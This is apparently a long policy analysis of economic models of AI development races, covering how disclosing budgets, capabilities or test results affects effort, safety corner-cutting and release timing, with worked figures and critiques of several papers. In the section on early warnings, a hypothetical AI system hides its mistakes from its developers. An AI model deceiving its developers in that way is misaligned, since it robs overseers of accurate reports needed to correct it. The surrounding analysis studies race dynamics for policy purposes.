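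Moving in turn raises total spending only if there are at least three players, since two identical players spend the same either way. The effect grows quickly with the number of players. Five who move one after another spend more in total than 24 who move at once. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) implies that three players who each value winning at 100 spend 66.7 in total when none sees the others' effort, 75 when two move together after seeing the first player's effort, and 78.9 when all three move in turn. Their combined payoff falls from 33.3 to 25 and then to 21.1, because they spend more on the same prize.

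Hinnosaar's result gives a regulator that wants less effort a reason to keep research budgets secret. In the earlier case, effort falls when Birch goes first. Hinnosaar's result differs only because his players are identical, so there is no weak player who could lead a stronger one to reduce its effort by holding back. Leading AI companies differ in money, staff and chips, so neither case matches them exactly. The more alike they are, the more seriously a regulator should take the risk that publishing budgets speeds up spending.

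### Contests that the biggest spender always wins

In a Tullock contest, a company that is slightly behind still has a good chance of winning. The all-pay contest is the other extreme: whoever spends the most is certain to win, and everyone else loses what they spent. A race in which a small lead captures the whole market would be closer to an all-pay contest.

Disclosing valuations lowers effort in an all-pay contest between individuals. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026) traces this result to Morath and Münster (2008) and extends it to players who first decide whether to take part. When valuations are private in the example of 100 and 60, a company with a valuation of 60 spends a random amount between 0 and 30, and one with a valuation of 100 spends a random amount between 30 and 80. They randomize because a predictable amount would be easy to beat.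 Expected total effort is 70.

If valuations are public, a company at 60 that faces one at 100 spends nothing 40% of the time. The stronger company knows this and can spend less too. A mixed pair then spends 48 on average, compared with 70 under secrecy. Two companies at 60 spend more than they would under secrecy, because each learns that it has a real chance. Averaged over all the pairs, disclosure reduces total spending from 70 to 64, about 9%. The same disclosure has no effect in the simultaneous Tullock contest, so its value to a regulator depends heavily on how decisive the race is.

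Boosey and colleagues found that this result doesn't always hold when groups compete. Members of a group tend to leave the work to each other. If they learn about their own teammates but not about other groups, they coordinate better and total investment rises. If everyone learns about all the groups, total investment can rise or fall. Sharing information within an alliance of companies could therefore intensify its race against another alliance.

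The order of moves has more extreme effects in an all-pay contest too. Suppose everyone knows the valuations and a later player wins by matching an earlier one. If Alder, which values the prize at 100, moves first, it spends 60, just enough to make Birch give up. If Birch moves first, it would have to spend 100 to keep Alder out, so it spends nothing, and Alder wins without spending anything either. Total effort is either 60 or zero, compared with 48 if they move at the same time.

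Deng, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with sequential entry and incomplete information*, studied the harder case in which abilities are private and many players may move in several periods. They found that a later position always brings a higher expected payoff. A late player can see the effort it has to match and stay out if that is too much, while an early player has to guess. If the players choose their own timing, all of them wait for the last period, and the contest becomes simultaneous. The result still holds if losers forfeit only part of what they put in.

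This is the opposite of Hinnosaar's finding that earlier players do better. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of contest. In a Tullock contest, a large early effort makes it less worthwhile for others to spend, but in an all-pay contest they also learn exactly what they need to beat. A regulator that tried to set the order in which AI companies move would need to know roughly how decisive the race was to predict which of them would want to go first.

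### When one player knows less than the other

A company that has published its accounts for years may face a newcomer about which little is known. Fu (2006), in *Endogenous timing of contest with asymmetric information*, models a contest with this kind of imbalance and lets the players choose when to move. Whenever they move in turn, the uninformed player, here the established company, goes first. Under assumptions that Fu considers plausible, both players are better off than if they had moved simultaneously, and total spending is lower.

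Some such assumptions are necessary, as a calculation with Ludwig's rule for winning shows. Suppose Birch is known to value winning at 60 and doesn't know whether Alder values it at 60 or 100. If Birch moves first instead of at the same time as Alder, expected total effort falls from 33.9 to 30.5. If Birch instead values winning at 100, moving first raises the total from 43.6 to 50.8. A weak uninformed player reduces its effort to avoid provoking its rival, while a strong one increases its effort to discourage its rival.

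In *Where Ignorance is Bliss, 'tis Folly to be Wise*, Denter and Sisak (2010) asked whether the law should make a player reveal its valuation when the other player's valuation is already public. In their model, both players move at once, and player A's public valuation lies between player B's two possible valuations, H (high) and L (low). They found that the answer depends on whether A's valuation is above or below √(HL), which is about 77 when H is 100 and L is 60.

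Suppose A values winning at 90 and B is equally likely to value it at 100 or 60, so A's valuation is above B's average. If B's valuation is 100, revealing it makes the contest more even and increases effort. If it is 60, revealing it makes A put in slightly less effort, which improves B's chances. A change in B's chances matters more to B when it values winning more, so its possible loss at 100 outweighs its possible gain at 60. Before learning its own valuation, B would therefore rather keep it secret. A would also rather not know it. A disclosure mandate would override this shared preference and raise total effort.

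If A is at 65, both players prefer disclosure, and total effort falls when B discloses. A mandate would be harmless but unnecessary. Denter and Sisak conclude that the players should often be left to decide for themselves.

Their argument is elegant, but the mandate barely changes effort in this example. It raises expected effort from 41.6 to 41.7 when A is at 90, and lowers it from 35.4 to 35.3 when A is at 65. A government with any other reason to want disclosure, such as warning hospitals about a new kind of attack, could reasonably ignore an effect of this size. Denter and Sisak also found that the players agree less often as contests become more sensitive to effort, and that leaving the choice to them is then no longer best either.

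### Would rivals disclose voluntarily, or lie?

A player that would like to promise secrecy may be unable to keep the promise. Suppose A's valuation is 90 and B has just learned that its own is 60. If B can prove this, it will, because A will then compete a little less hard. But if weak players always disclose, A can infer that a silent player is strong. A therefore learns B's valuation whether or not B discloses it, even though B would have preferred a binding rule of silence before learning its valuation.

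*Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests* (Ewerhart and Lareida, 2024) shows that this unravelling also happens when both players have private information, provided the contest is "uniformly asymmetric". Roughly, this means that everyone knows who the favourite is and is unsure only about the size of the advantage. The weakest possible underdog reveals itself so that the favourite will spend less. If Alder is at 100, it spends 23.4 against a Birch at 60 but only 20.4 against a Birch at 40, so a Birch at 40 wants Alder to know. The strongest possible favourite reveals itself to discourage the underdog from spending. The weakest underdog and strongest favourite among those remaining then have the same reasons to reveal themselves, and so on until all have done so.

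Where this works, a mandate adds nothing because the players would disclose anyway. But Ewerhart and Lareida found that voluntary disclosure may fail if the two players look too similar in advance, if they can commit to a disclosure policy, or if they can't prove what they say. The first condition is a serious obstacle for frontier AI because two leading companies may each have good reason to think they could be ahead. In a review of the literature, Serena also notes that players have no incentive to disclose in all-pay contests, although they may in Tullock contests.

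Disclosure doesn't work without proof. A Birch at 40 would like to tell Alder that it is weak, but a Birch at 60 would also like to seem weak and could send the same message, so Alder has no reason to believe it. Ewerhart and Lareida found that players always ignore such unverifiable claims, even when a trusted third party passes them on. Denter and Sisak found something similar for signals that cost money but prove nothing. Against a strong rival, a player with a high valuation can always afford to copy the signal of one with a low valuation, so the rival learns nothing from it.

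A regulator that tried to calm a race by sending the weaker company first would have the same difficulty. Suppose it asks Alder and Birch for their valuations, publishes the answers and sends the company with the lower answer first, with a coin toss for ties. Alder answers honestly, and its valuation is equally likely to be 100 or 60. If Birch's valuation is 60, it can expect a payoff of 12 by saying so and 15.4 by claiming 100. The lie helps when Alder's valuation is also 60, because Alder has to go first, believes it faces a stronger rival and spends 9 instead of 15. Here a weak company exaggerates its strength, but in the previous example it wanted to prove its weakness, so a regulator couldn't correct the answers by assuming that companies always lie in the same direction.

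## Does knowing rivals' capabilities make an AI race safer?

Knowing rivals' capabilities sometimes makes an AI race safer. Rivals tend to take more care when they learn that they are far apart and to cut corners when they learn that they are nearly level. The added care usually outweighs the corner-cutting, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. In an AI race, unlike the contests in the last section, a company can also improve its chances of winning by spending less time on safety, which raises the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone.

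### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it. Each company has a capability c, which is how fast it could build a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its score is

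score = c − s

The company with the highest score always wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

If the winning company's system works, that company gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is called enmity. If there is a disaster, every company gets 0. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a company doesn't mind who wins.

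Suppose Alder and Birch know each other's capabilities and Alder leads by Δ. The winner's safety is then

s = Δ / e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. To see why, consider Birch's options. It can overtake Alder by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets Alder win, it gets (1 − e)s. Birch accepts defeat only if the second payoff is at least as large as the first, which requires s to be no more than Δ/e. Alder wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses exactly that level.

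If enmity is 0.9 and Alder's capability is 1.5 to Birch's 1.4, then Alder's safety is the gap of 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 11%, and the chance of disaster is 89%. If Birch's capability is only 0.5, the gap is 1.0, which is larger than the enmity, so Alder can choose complete safety.

Because capability here means speed, a test score reveals it only in part, as with the valuations in the last section.

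### Why more information can raise the risk

Now suppose Alder knows its own capability but not Birch's, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal probability. A formula in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) implies that Alder's safety would be c / (1 + e). With a capability c of 1.5, that is 79%. The chance of disaster is 21% whether Birch is close behind or far behind, because Alder can't tell the difference. Disclosure would lower that chance to zero if Birch were at 0.5 and raise it to 89% if Birch were at 1.4.

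The table averages over all the capabilities that two companies might have. The figures are calculated from the formulas in the two papers.

| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0% | 8% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |

In the first two rows, each increase in knowledge raises the risk of disaster. A company that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or endanger a win it would have had anyway, so it is careful. A company that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and one that also knows its rival's cuts corners if the two are close.

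Most of the danger comes from races between two weak companies when capabilities are private, and from close races, whether the companies are weak or strong, when capabilities are public. Races between two weak companies are dangerous because even the winner can give up little speed for safety. Widening the range of capabilities makes both kinds of race rarer, but races between two weak companies decline faster, so disclosure looks much worse in the second row than in the first.

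The last two rows show that disclosure can slightly reduce the risk even in this model. With low enmity, companies cut corners only if the race is extremely close. With a narrow range of capabilities, nearly every race is dangerous anyway.

In Bova and colleagues' model, an agreement to share the winnings could make disclosure less dangerous, because the risk depends on enmity and sharing makes losing less painful. They study a "windfall clause", under which companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner must donate half, and the companies consider a donated dollar half as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The risk in the first row with public capabilities then falls from 38% to 27%. The study also found that companies would rarely want to leave such an agreement after learning each other's capabilities.

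### What changes when the leader can lose?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the company with the best score always wins. Real research also depends on luck, and a team that is slightly behind may make the breakthrough first. Emery-Xu and colleagues add this to the model and leave most of the rest alone. They write about two countries racing for a military technology, but the mathematics applies equally to two companies. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

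e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time, so the race is close to a coin toss. If m is 6, the same lead wins 65% of the time, and if m is 20, it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model becomes the one from 2016.

They compare the same three cases as in the table. Races in which companies know no one's capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as races in which each company knows only its own. This has little practical use, since a company can hardly avoid learning how good its own engineers are. A disclosure law would make private capabilities public, and whether that makes the race safer depends on decisiveness (m). In their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44,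 public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is 6, the race is already fairly predictable: if two companies are equally safe and have an average gap in capability, the more capable one has about a 95% chance of finishing ahead of the other.

When m is infinite, the formulas give a risk of about 49% with these values, whether capabilities are public or private. The harm from disclosure therefore peaks at some level of decisiveness between 6 and infinity.

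Luck makes disclosure safer by weakening the incentive to cut safety in a close race. If Alder knows that Birch is just behind and the better score always wins, a tiny cut in safety can decide the winner. If luck also matters, the same cut only slightly improves a company's chance of winning, so both companies quickly become more careful as luck matters more. When capabilities are private, each company expects a larger gap, so a little luck barely changes its chance of winning and it adjusts its safety much more slowly. Luck also allows a weak company that has cut corners to beat a careful leader, but disclosure reduces this danger by showing the weak company that it is too far behind for cutting corners to help much.

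A race with an enormous prize can still have low decisiveness if luck mostly determines who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research and high once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and secrecy and spending had increased. An AI race may be decisive in some respects and not in others. If more computing power reliably produces a better model, a company with more chips has a dependable lead, but a new training method could still come from anyone.

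The risk depends on how decisive the companies believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unjustified hype about rapid, certain progress may raise it. A disclosure could do the same. If Alder published a chart showing that Heron's abilities had grown exactly as Alder had predicted, Birch would learn both the size of the gap and that money reliably buys progress.

In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, because both sides run dangerous tests during the race, the risk goes up whether or not capabilities are public. Each side then benefits less from its own caution. This version is probably closer to frontier AI, where a company in second place also uses its most capable models internally before release.

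Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only four, compared with its own 40, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of this buildup. Learning about a rival's capabilities had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead. They launched a satellite of their own within four months. These examples are weak evidence for the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and because building missiles quickly is not the same as building them carelessly.

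If a regulator published capabilities only when companies were far apart, hoping to keep only the calming effect, companies that knew the rule would learn from the regulator's silence that they were close.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In the models so far, each company chooses its level of safety once, but in a longer race it can watch its rival and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced of their technologies and disappears only when both have stopped. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each company would like to stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop alone.

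If two racing companies can each see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends before the technology goes beyond a certain point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with no advancing competitor left to fear, will stop too. If the news takes time to arrive, the first company to stop falls behind while its rival carries on unaware, and the risk of disaster continues. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. With fast enough news, both companies stop in every equilibrium, but because each prefers to stop second, the race runs slightly past the point where it would otherwise have ended.

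Faster news about a rival is no longer clearly an improvement when each company suspects that the other may never stop racing under any circumstances. To end the race, one company can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop at an agreed moment. Faster news helps with the first approach because a willing rival follows sooner. It hinders the second because a company loses less by racing past the agreed moment until it has checked that its rival has stopped. If both companies wait for that check, neither stops.

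Fudenberg and Koh give an example that works out as follows when each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop:

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What two willing companies can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units of time | Stop together, though racing forever is also an equilibrium |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 | Race until disaster |
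| Less than about 0.6 | Stop, because it now pays to go first if the other would otherwise race on |

Speeding up news from slow to fairly fast could therefore make disaster certain, and speeding it up further could prevent it. The exact numbers come from invented values, including a very high risk of disaster, so only the pattern matters.

In this model, a developer learns that a rival has stopped development. A test score for a finished AI system doesn't reveal this. If Alder reported Heron's results in March, Birch would still not know in June whether Alder was training a successor. Regular reports on training runs would come much closer to providing that information. Stopping is also permanent in the model, unlike OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026.

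### The delay before a rival can see progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, allows companies to slow down and speed up again. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September 2026 to "pace the frontier". In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the top speed of AI development, and pacing means advancing no faster than safety research does. There is no risk of disaster as long as the leading company's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle.

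Two self-interested companies can keep to a safe speed without a government to enforce it if racing is dangerous enough. Each holds back because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. If the danger is too low, this threat doesn't work because both would rather race anyway. If the danger is very high, neither wants to race even when it could do so unnoticed. In between, the result depends on how long a company can hide its progress, because it can use that time to build a lead that its rival can't easily close.

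An example calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas shows how much the delay can matter. Suppose that, at full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 20%. Both companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The risk of disaster is the same however far the leader goes beyond the safe level.

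| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safe level | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | None |
| 11% | About 6 months |
| 12% | About 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Companies can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a company that secretly races exposes itself to the disaster too. Nobody knows the true annual risk of disaster from frontier AI, and a company that thinks it is 9% won't pace itself however much its rivals disclose. Transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing by both companies remains an equilibrium even if the delay is very short.

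This has a consequence for staged release, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose Alder starts using Heron internally in April and opens it to the public in September. If Alder says nothing until September, each extra month of staging keeps Birch from seeing Alder's progress for another month. Staging without disclosure may therefore make pacing harder. In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. But Alder's engineers would already be using Heron to build its successor, so the temptation to race in secret is probably stronger than in the model.

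Alder could reduce the problem by publishing Heron's results when the first stage begins, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, although Birch still wouldn't know about the months of development before that. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the delay further. That would work only if Birch learned something from the evaluator's work. The summaries of internal-use risk that California requires are confidential, so they don't reassure a rival unless it can see officials acting on them.

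The earlier warning about close rivals may not hold when companies can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two pacing companies are exactly level and both know it, yet neither cuts corners, because each can respond later if the other speeds up. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, companies have no later chance to respond, so a close rival is only a threat. Disclosing a single result just before a decisive launch may therefore be dangerous, while continuous disclosure over several years may help the same companies hold back.

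### What people did in an experimental race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in AI races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them to play companies competing to develop a technology. After dropouts and exclusions, the main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

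In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also earned more money in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each later one. The player in front at the end won a prize much larger than the payments from a typical race. However, a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

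Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to one caption, Unsafe choices were more common at the higher risks, while the effect sizes and the discussion imply that they were less common.

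The paper's title, which refers to the effect of falling behind, overstates the evidence. The effect comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which did not account for how the effect of a lead might depend on the previous choices, also found slightly more Unsafe play by those ahead.

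The evidence that players copied each other is stronger. In the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This finding was also exploratory, and in the preregistered type of analysis it was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, since each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

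The experiment doesn't test disclosure, because every player could always see the opponent's position, past choices and accumulated risk. A test would need a second group that couldn't see them. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to worry about a disaster caused by a careless opponent. The copying suggests that it may matter which facts companies disclose. Alder might skip its safety tests if it hears that Birch skipped them, but complete them if it sees proof that Birch did.

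### Warnings that rivals don't believe

So far, disclosure has meant telling a rival how far ahead or behind a company is. A company might also discover that the technology itself is more dangerous than anyone thought. Suppose Alder finds that Heron hides its mistakes from its developers, and Birch is training a similar model. Both would be safer if Birch knew. But Alder would also benefit if Birch slowed down over a false alarm, so Birch may suspect that Alder is exaggerating.

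*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, studies two AI laboratories in a race. Each has a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which the laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning may then fail to produce joint action.

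The second result is that a laboratory can damage its credibility by sharing only its most alarming evidence. A calculation separate from the paper's model shows how. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that models like Heron are dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If Alder runs one test and reports an alarm, Birch should raise its estimate to 50%. Suppose instead Birch knows that Alder runs five independent tests and would report an alarm from any of them without mentioning the others. A reported alarm should then raise Birch's estimate only to 27%, because about two-thirds of safe models would set off at least one false alarm in five tests.

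Requiring Alder to report every test, including the reassuring ones, would make its warnings more believable. The rule would help even if Alder didn't intend to mislead anyone, because Birch can't observe Alder's intentions.

The paper also finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. A company with a similar model could repeat Alder's test within weeks, while one that is two years behind would have to take Alder's word for it. This complicates any disclosure policy, because the rival most likely to believe the warning is also the one most likely to cut corners if it learns how close it is to Alder. Evidence detailed enough to prove the danger may also reveal how capable Heron is. Alder might do better to share the test, so that Birch can run it on its own model, and withhold Heron's other results.

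## How do competitive incentives limit disclosure and staging?

A company that holds back a model bears most of the loss, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the benefit. Companies will therefore tend to keep release stages short and drop promises that their competitors don't match. A rule that binds every competitor can reduce this pressure, but no single government can impose one on all of them, and a rule that controls the wrong thing may have little effect.

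### Releasing too early and waiting too long

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can each release a model now or test it privately and release it later. Nobody knows at first whether a model is safe. If a company releases an unsafe model, it causes a disaster, and the company pays for part of the damage and withdraws the model. A company that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market after the other enters. The two models are likely to share flaws because AI companies build them in similar ways, so each company can learn about its own model from the other's release.

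The table shows two examples calculated from the formulas. In each, Alder's and Birch's models are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe model that has the whole market earns 100 per period, and a disaster costs the companies 100 in total.

| Example | Both wait | Alder releases early, Birch waits | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% chance that the models are unsafe; tests catch every unsafe model; the first company keeps 80% of the market | 22.5 each | Alder 26, Birch 9 | 17.5 each |
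| 60% chance that the models are unsafe; tests catch three-quarters of unsafe models; the first company keeps 60% | 6.9 each | Alder 4, Birch 16 | 10 each |

In the first example, Alder and Birch each do better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and earn 17.5 instead of 22.5. They also run a 55% risk of a disaster that testing would have prevented.

In the second example, each company does better by waiting, because it can let the other take the risk and then copy a success or avoid a failure. Neither goes first, although both would earn more if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the companies' point of view. The public is better off with both waiting if the harm to society from a disaster would exceed about 1.2 times the value of a safe model to companies and consumers in one period,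 as it would for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### What would a fixed order do?

Suppose a regulator bars Birch from releasing early but lets Alder choose. In the first example, Alder still releases early, because it earns 26 instead of 22.5. The companies' total profit is 35, the same as if both had released early, and the risk of disaster is still 55%.

The rule works better if the first company keeps 70% of the market instead of 80%. Alder then earns 21.5 by releasing early alone and 22.5 if both wait, so it would release early only if it expected Birch to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Barring Birch from releasing early removes that fear, so both companies wait.

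In the second example, barring Birch changes nothing, because Alder already prefers to wait. The regulator would have to order Alder to go first or pay it to. Birch would gain so much from watching that it could compensate Alder and still benefit, but the public would bear most of the damage if the model were unsafe.

Choi and colleagues also show that society never does better when one company releases first than when both release early. Two releases can reveal more than one, and in their model they do no more damage, because the two companies split the same market. This assumption about damage may be reasonable for a faulty product whose harm grows with its number of users, but it is much less reasonable for misuse. An attacker who fails to get past Alder's safeguards can try Birch's, so a second dangerous model adds to the risk even if the number of users stays the same.

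Disclosure could help in the second example. The model assumes that each company keeps its test results to itself. If the companies had to share them, and their tests missed different flaws, an unsafe model would pass both tests only about 6% of the time. Each company could then expect to earn 18.1 by waiting, more than it gets from any outcome in that row of the table. Sharing results would not help in the first example, where the tests already catch every unsafe model and the companies rush anyway.

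Choi and colleagues suggest stopping the rush by making companies pay for more of the damage and by reducing the advantage of being first. One way to reduce that advantage is public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product, but that support would make staged release harder.

### Quality standards and waiting periods

Instead of changing the order, a regulator could set a minimum quality or a compulsory waiting period. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares the two and concludes that quality standards work while waiting periods backfire. However, the conclusion about waiting periods doesn't follow from the paper's equations. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete".

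In Qi's model, two companies improve their products over time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. In the main numerical example, that share is 70%. A company without rivals would release at time 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. Two competing companies release at 0.38, because each fears the other will go first. A minimum quality standard set at the level a product reaches at 2.64 solves the problem, since neither company can release anything worse.

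Now suppose that a company must announce that its model is finished, stop improving it and wait 0.19 before release. Both companies would still announce at 0.38, and at 0.57 they would release the same model that they would have released at 0.38 without the wait. The wait postpones the leader's release and the follower's release equally. It reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so the companies have no reason to announce earlier. Qi argues that both would announce at 0.19 and so release a worse model at 0.38, the same date as without the wait. However, the algebra in the preprint's appendix shows that they would not announce earlier, although the appendix then states the opposite.

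Qi accepts that the result would change if companies could keep improving their models during the wait, and claims that quality would then rise, but the equations don't support that claim either. Each company would announce 0.19 earlier, keep working and release at 0.38, just as it would without the rule. Only a wait longer than 0.38 would improve the model.

The preprint therefore gives no good reason to fear that a waiting period would make AI models worse, though it suggests that a short one won't make them better. Its analysis leaves out what defenders could do with the extra time.

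Qi also assumes that a better model is always a safer one. This makes sense for a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, but a few more months of work might make Heron better at breaking into networks. A minimum quality standard would have to measure Heron's safeguards separately from its abilities.

A brief extension to the model covers staged release. Qi argues that companies will shorten the limited stage as the advantage of being first grows, because they lose more customers by waiting, but only sketches a proof. The first stage of GPT-6 Astra's release lasted about a week, which fits this prediction, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for keeping it short.

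### A contest for a prize and a shared danger

Companies also choose how fast to develop their models, so the problem extends beyond release dates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons they might go faster than they would under a common rule. First, a company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but only at its rivals' expense. Second, a disaster at any company ruins them all, so each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

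Gan's model begins when AI can automate the coding work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. If they go more slowly, safety research has more time to reduce the danger. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total danger by at least

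N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the rate at which they discount future profits each month, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the first part is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a common rule that makes all three slow down together, the figure is r, or 0.25%.

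| Situation | Danger that a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Race in which each company bears all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) between the race and the common rule. If each company is first made to bear all the danger it adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for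 about 65% of the gap.

Many of the inputs are assumptions, including the discount rate, the size of the prize and the fixed 5% of computing power for safety research. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month length of a full-speed race are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the value of κ that made them do so. Gan therefore attributed to the contest any speed that the other forces couldn't explain.

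Gan tests some of these assumptions. If a full-speed race has a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is done first and 44% on average across both orders. If the chance is below about 12%, or the race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race. The model is more useful for showing how the two problems interact than for estimating how much danger the contest causes.

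Neither kind of disclosure now in use would end the contest. Birch can learn from a published test score that Heron is ahead, but the score doesn't help Birch catch up. In Gan's model, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every research finding immediately, because none of them could get ahead. Even a short delay before publication would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

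Audits of safety work don't remove competitive pressure. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if audits led companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would offset part of that gain by raising their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%.

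### When only one company slows down

If Alder alone adopted the pace of the common rule in Gan's model, its two rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. With Alder far behind, each rival would have about an even chance of winning the prize instead of one in three. Each would slow a little because it had more to lose from a disaster, but it would still have to beat the other rival. A calculation from Gan's formula shows that Alder's own chance of winning would fall from one in three to about 1%.

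Other economists are more optimistic about how rivals respond. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found that a company's credible promise to slow down leads its competitors to slow down too, and can leave all of them better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, and by speeding up if it is small. With the numbers Gan chose, a very small slowdown barely affects them.

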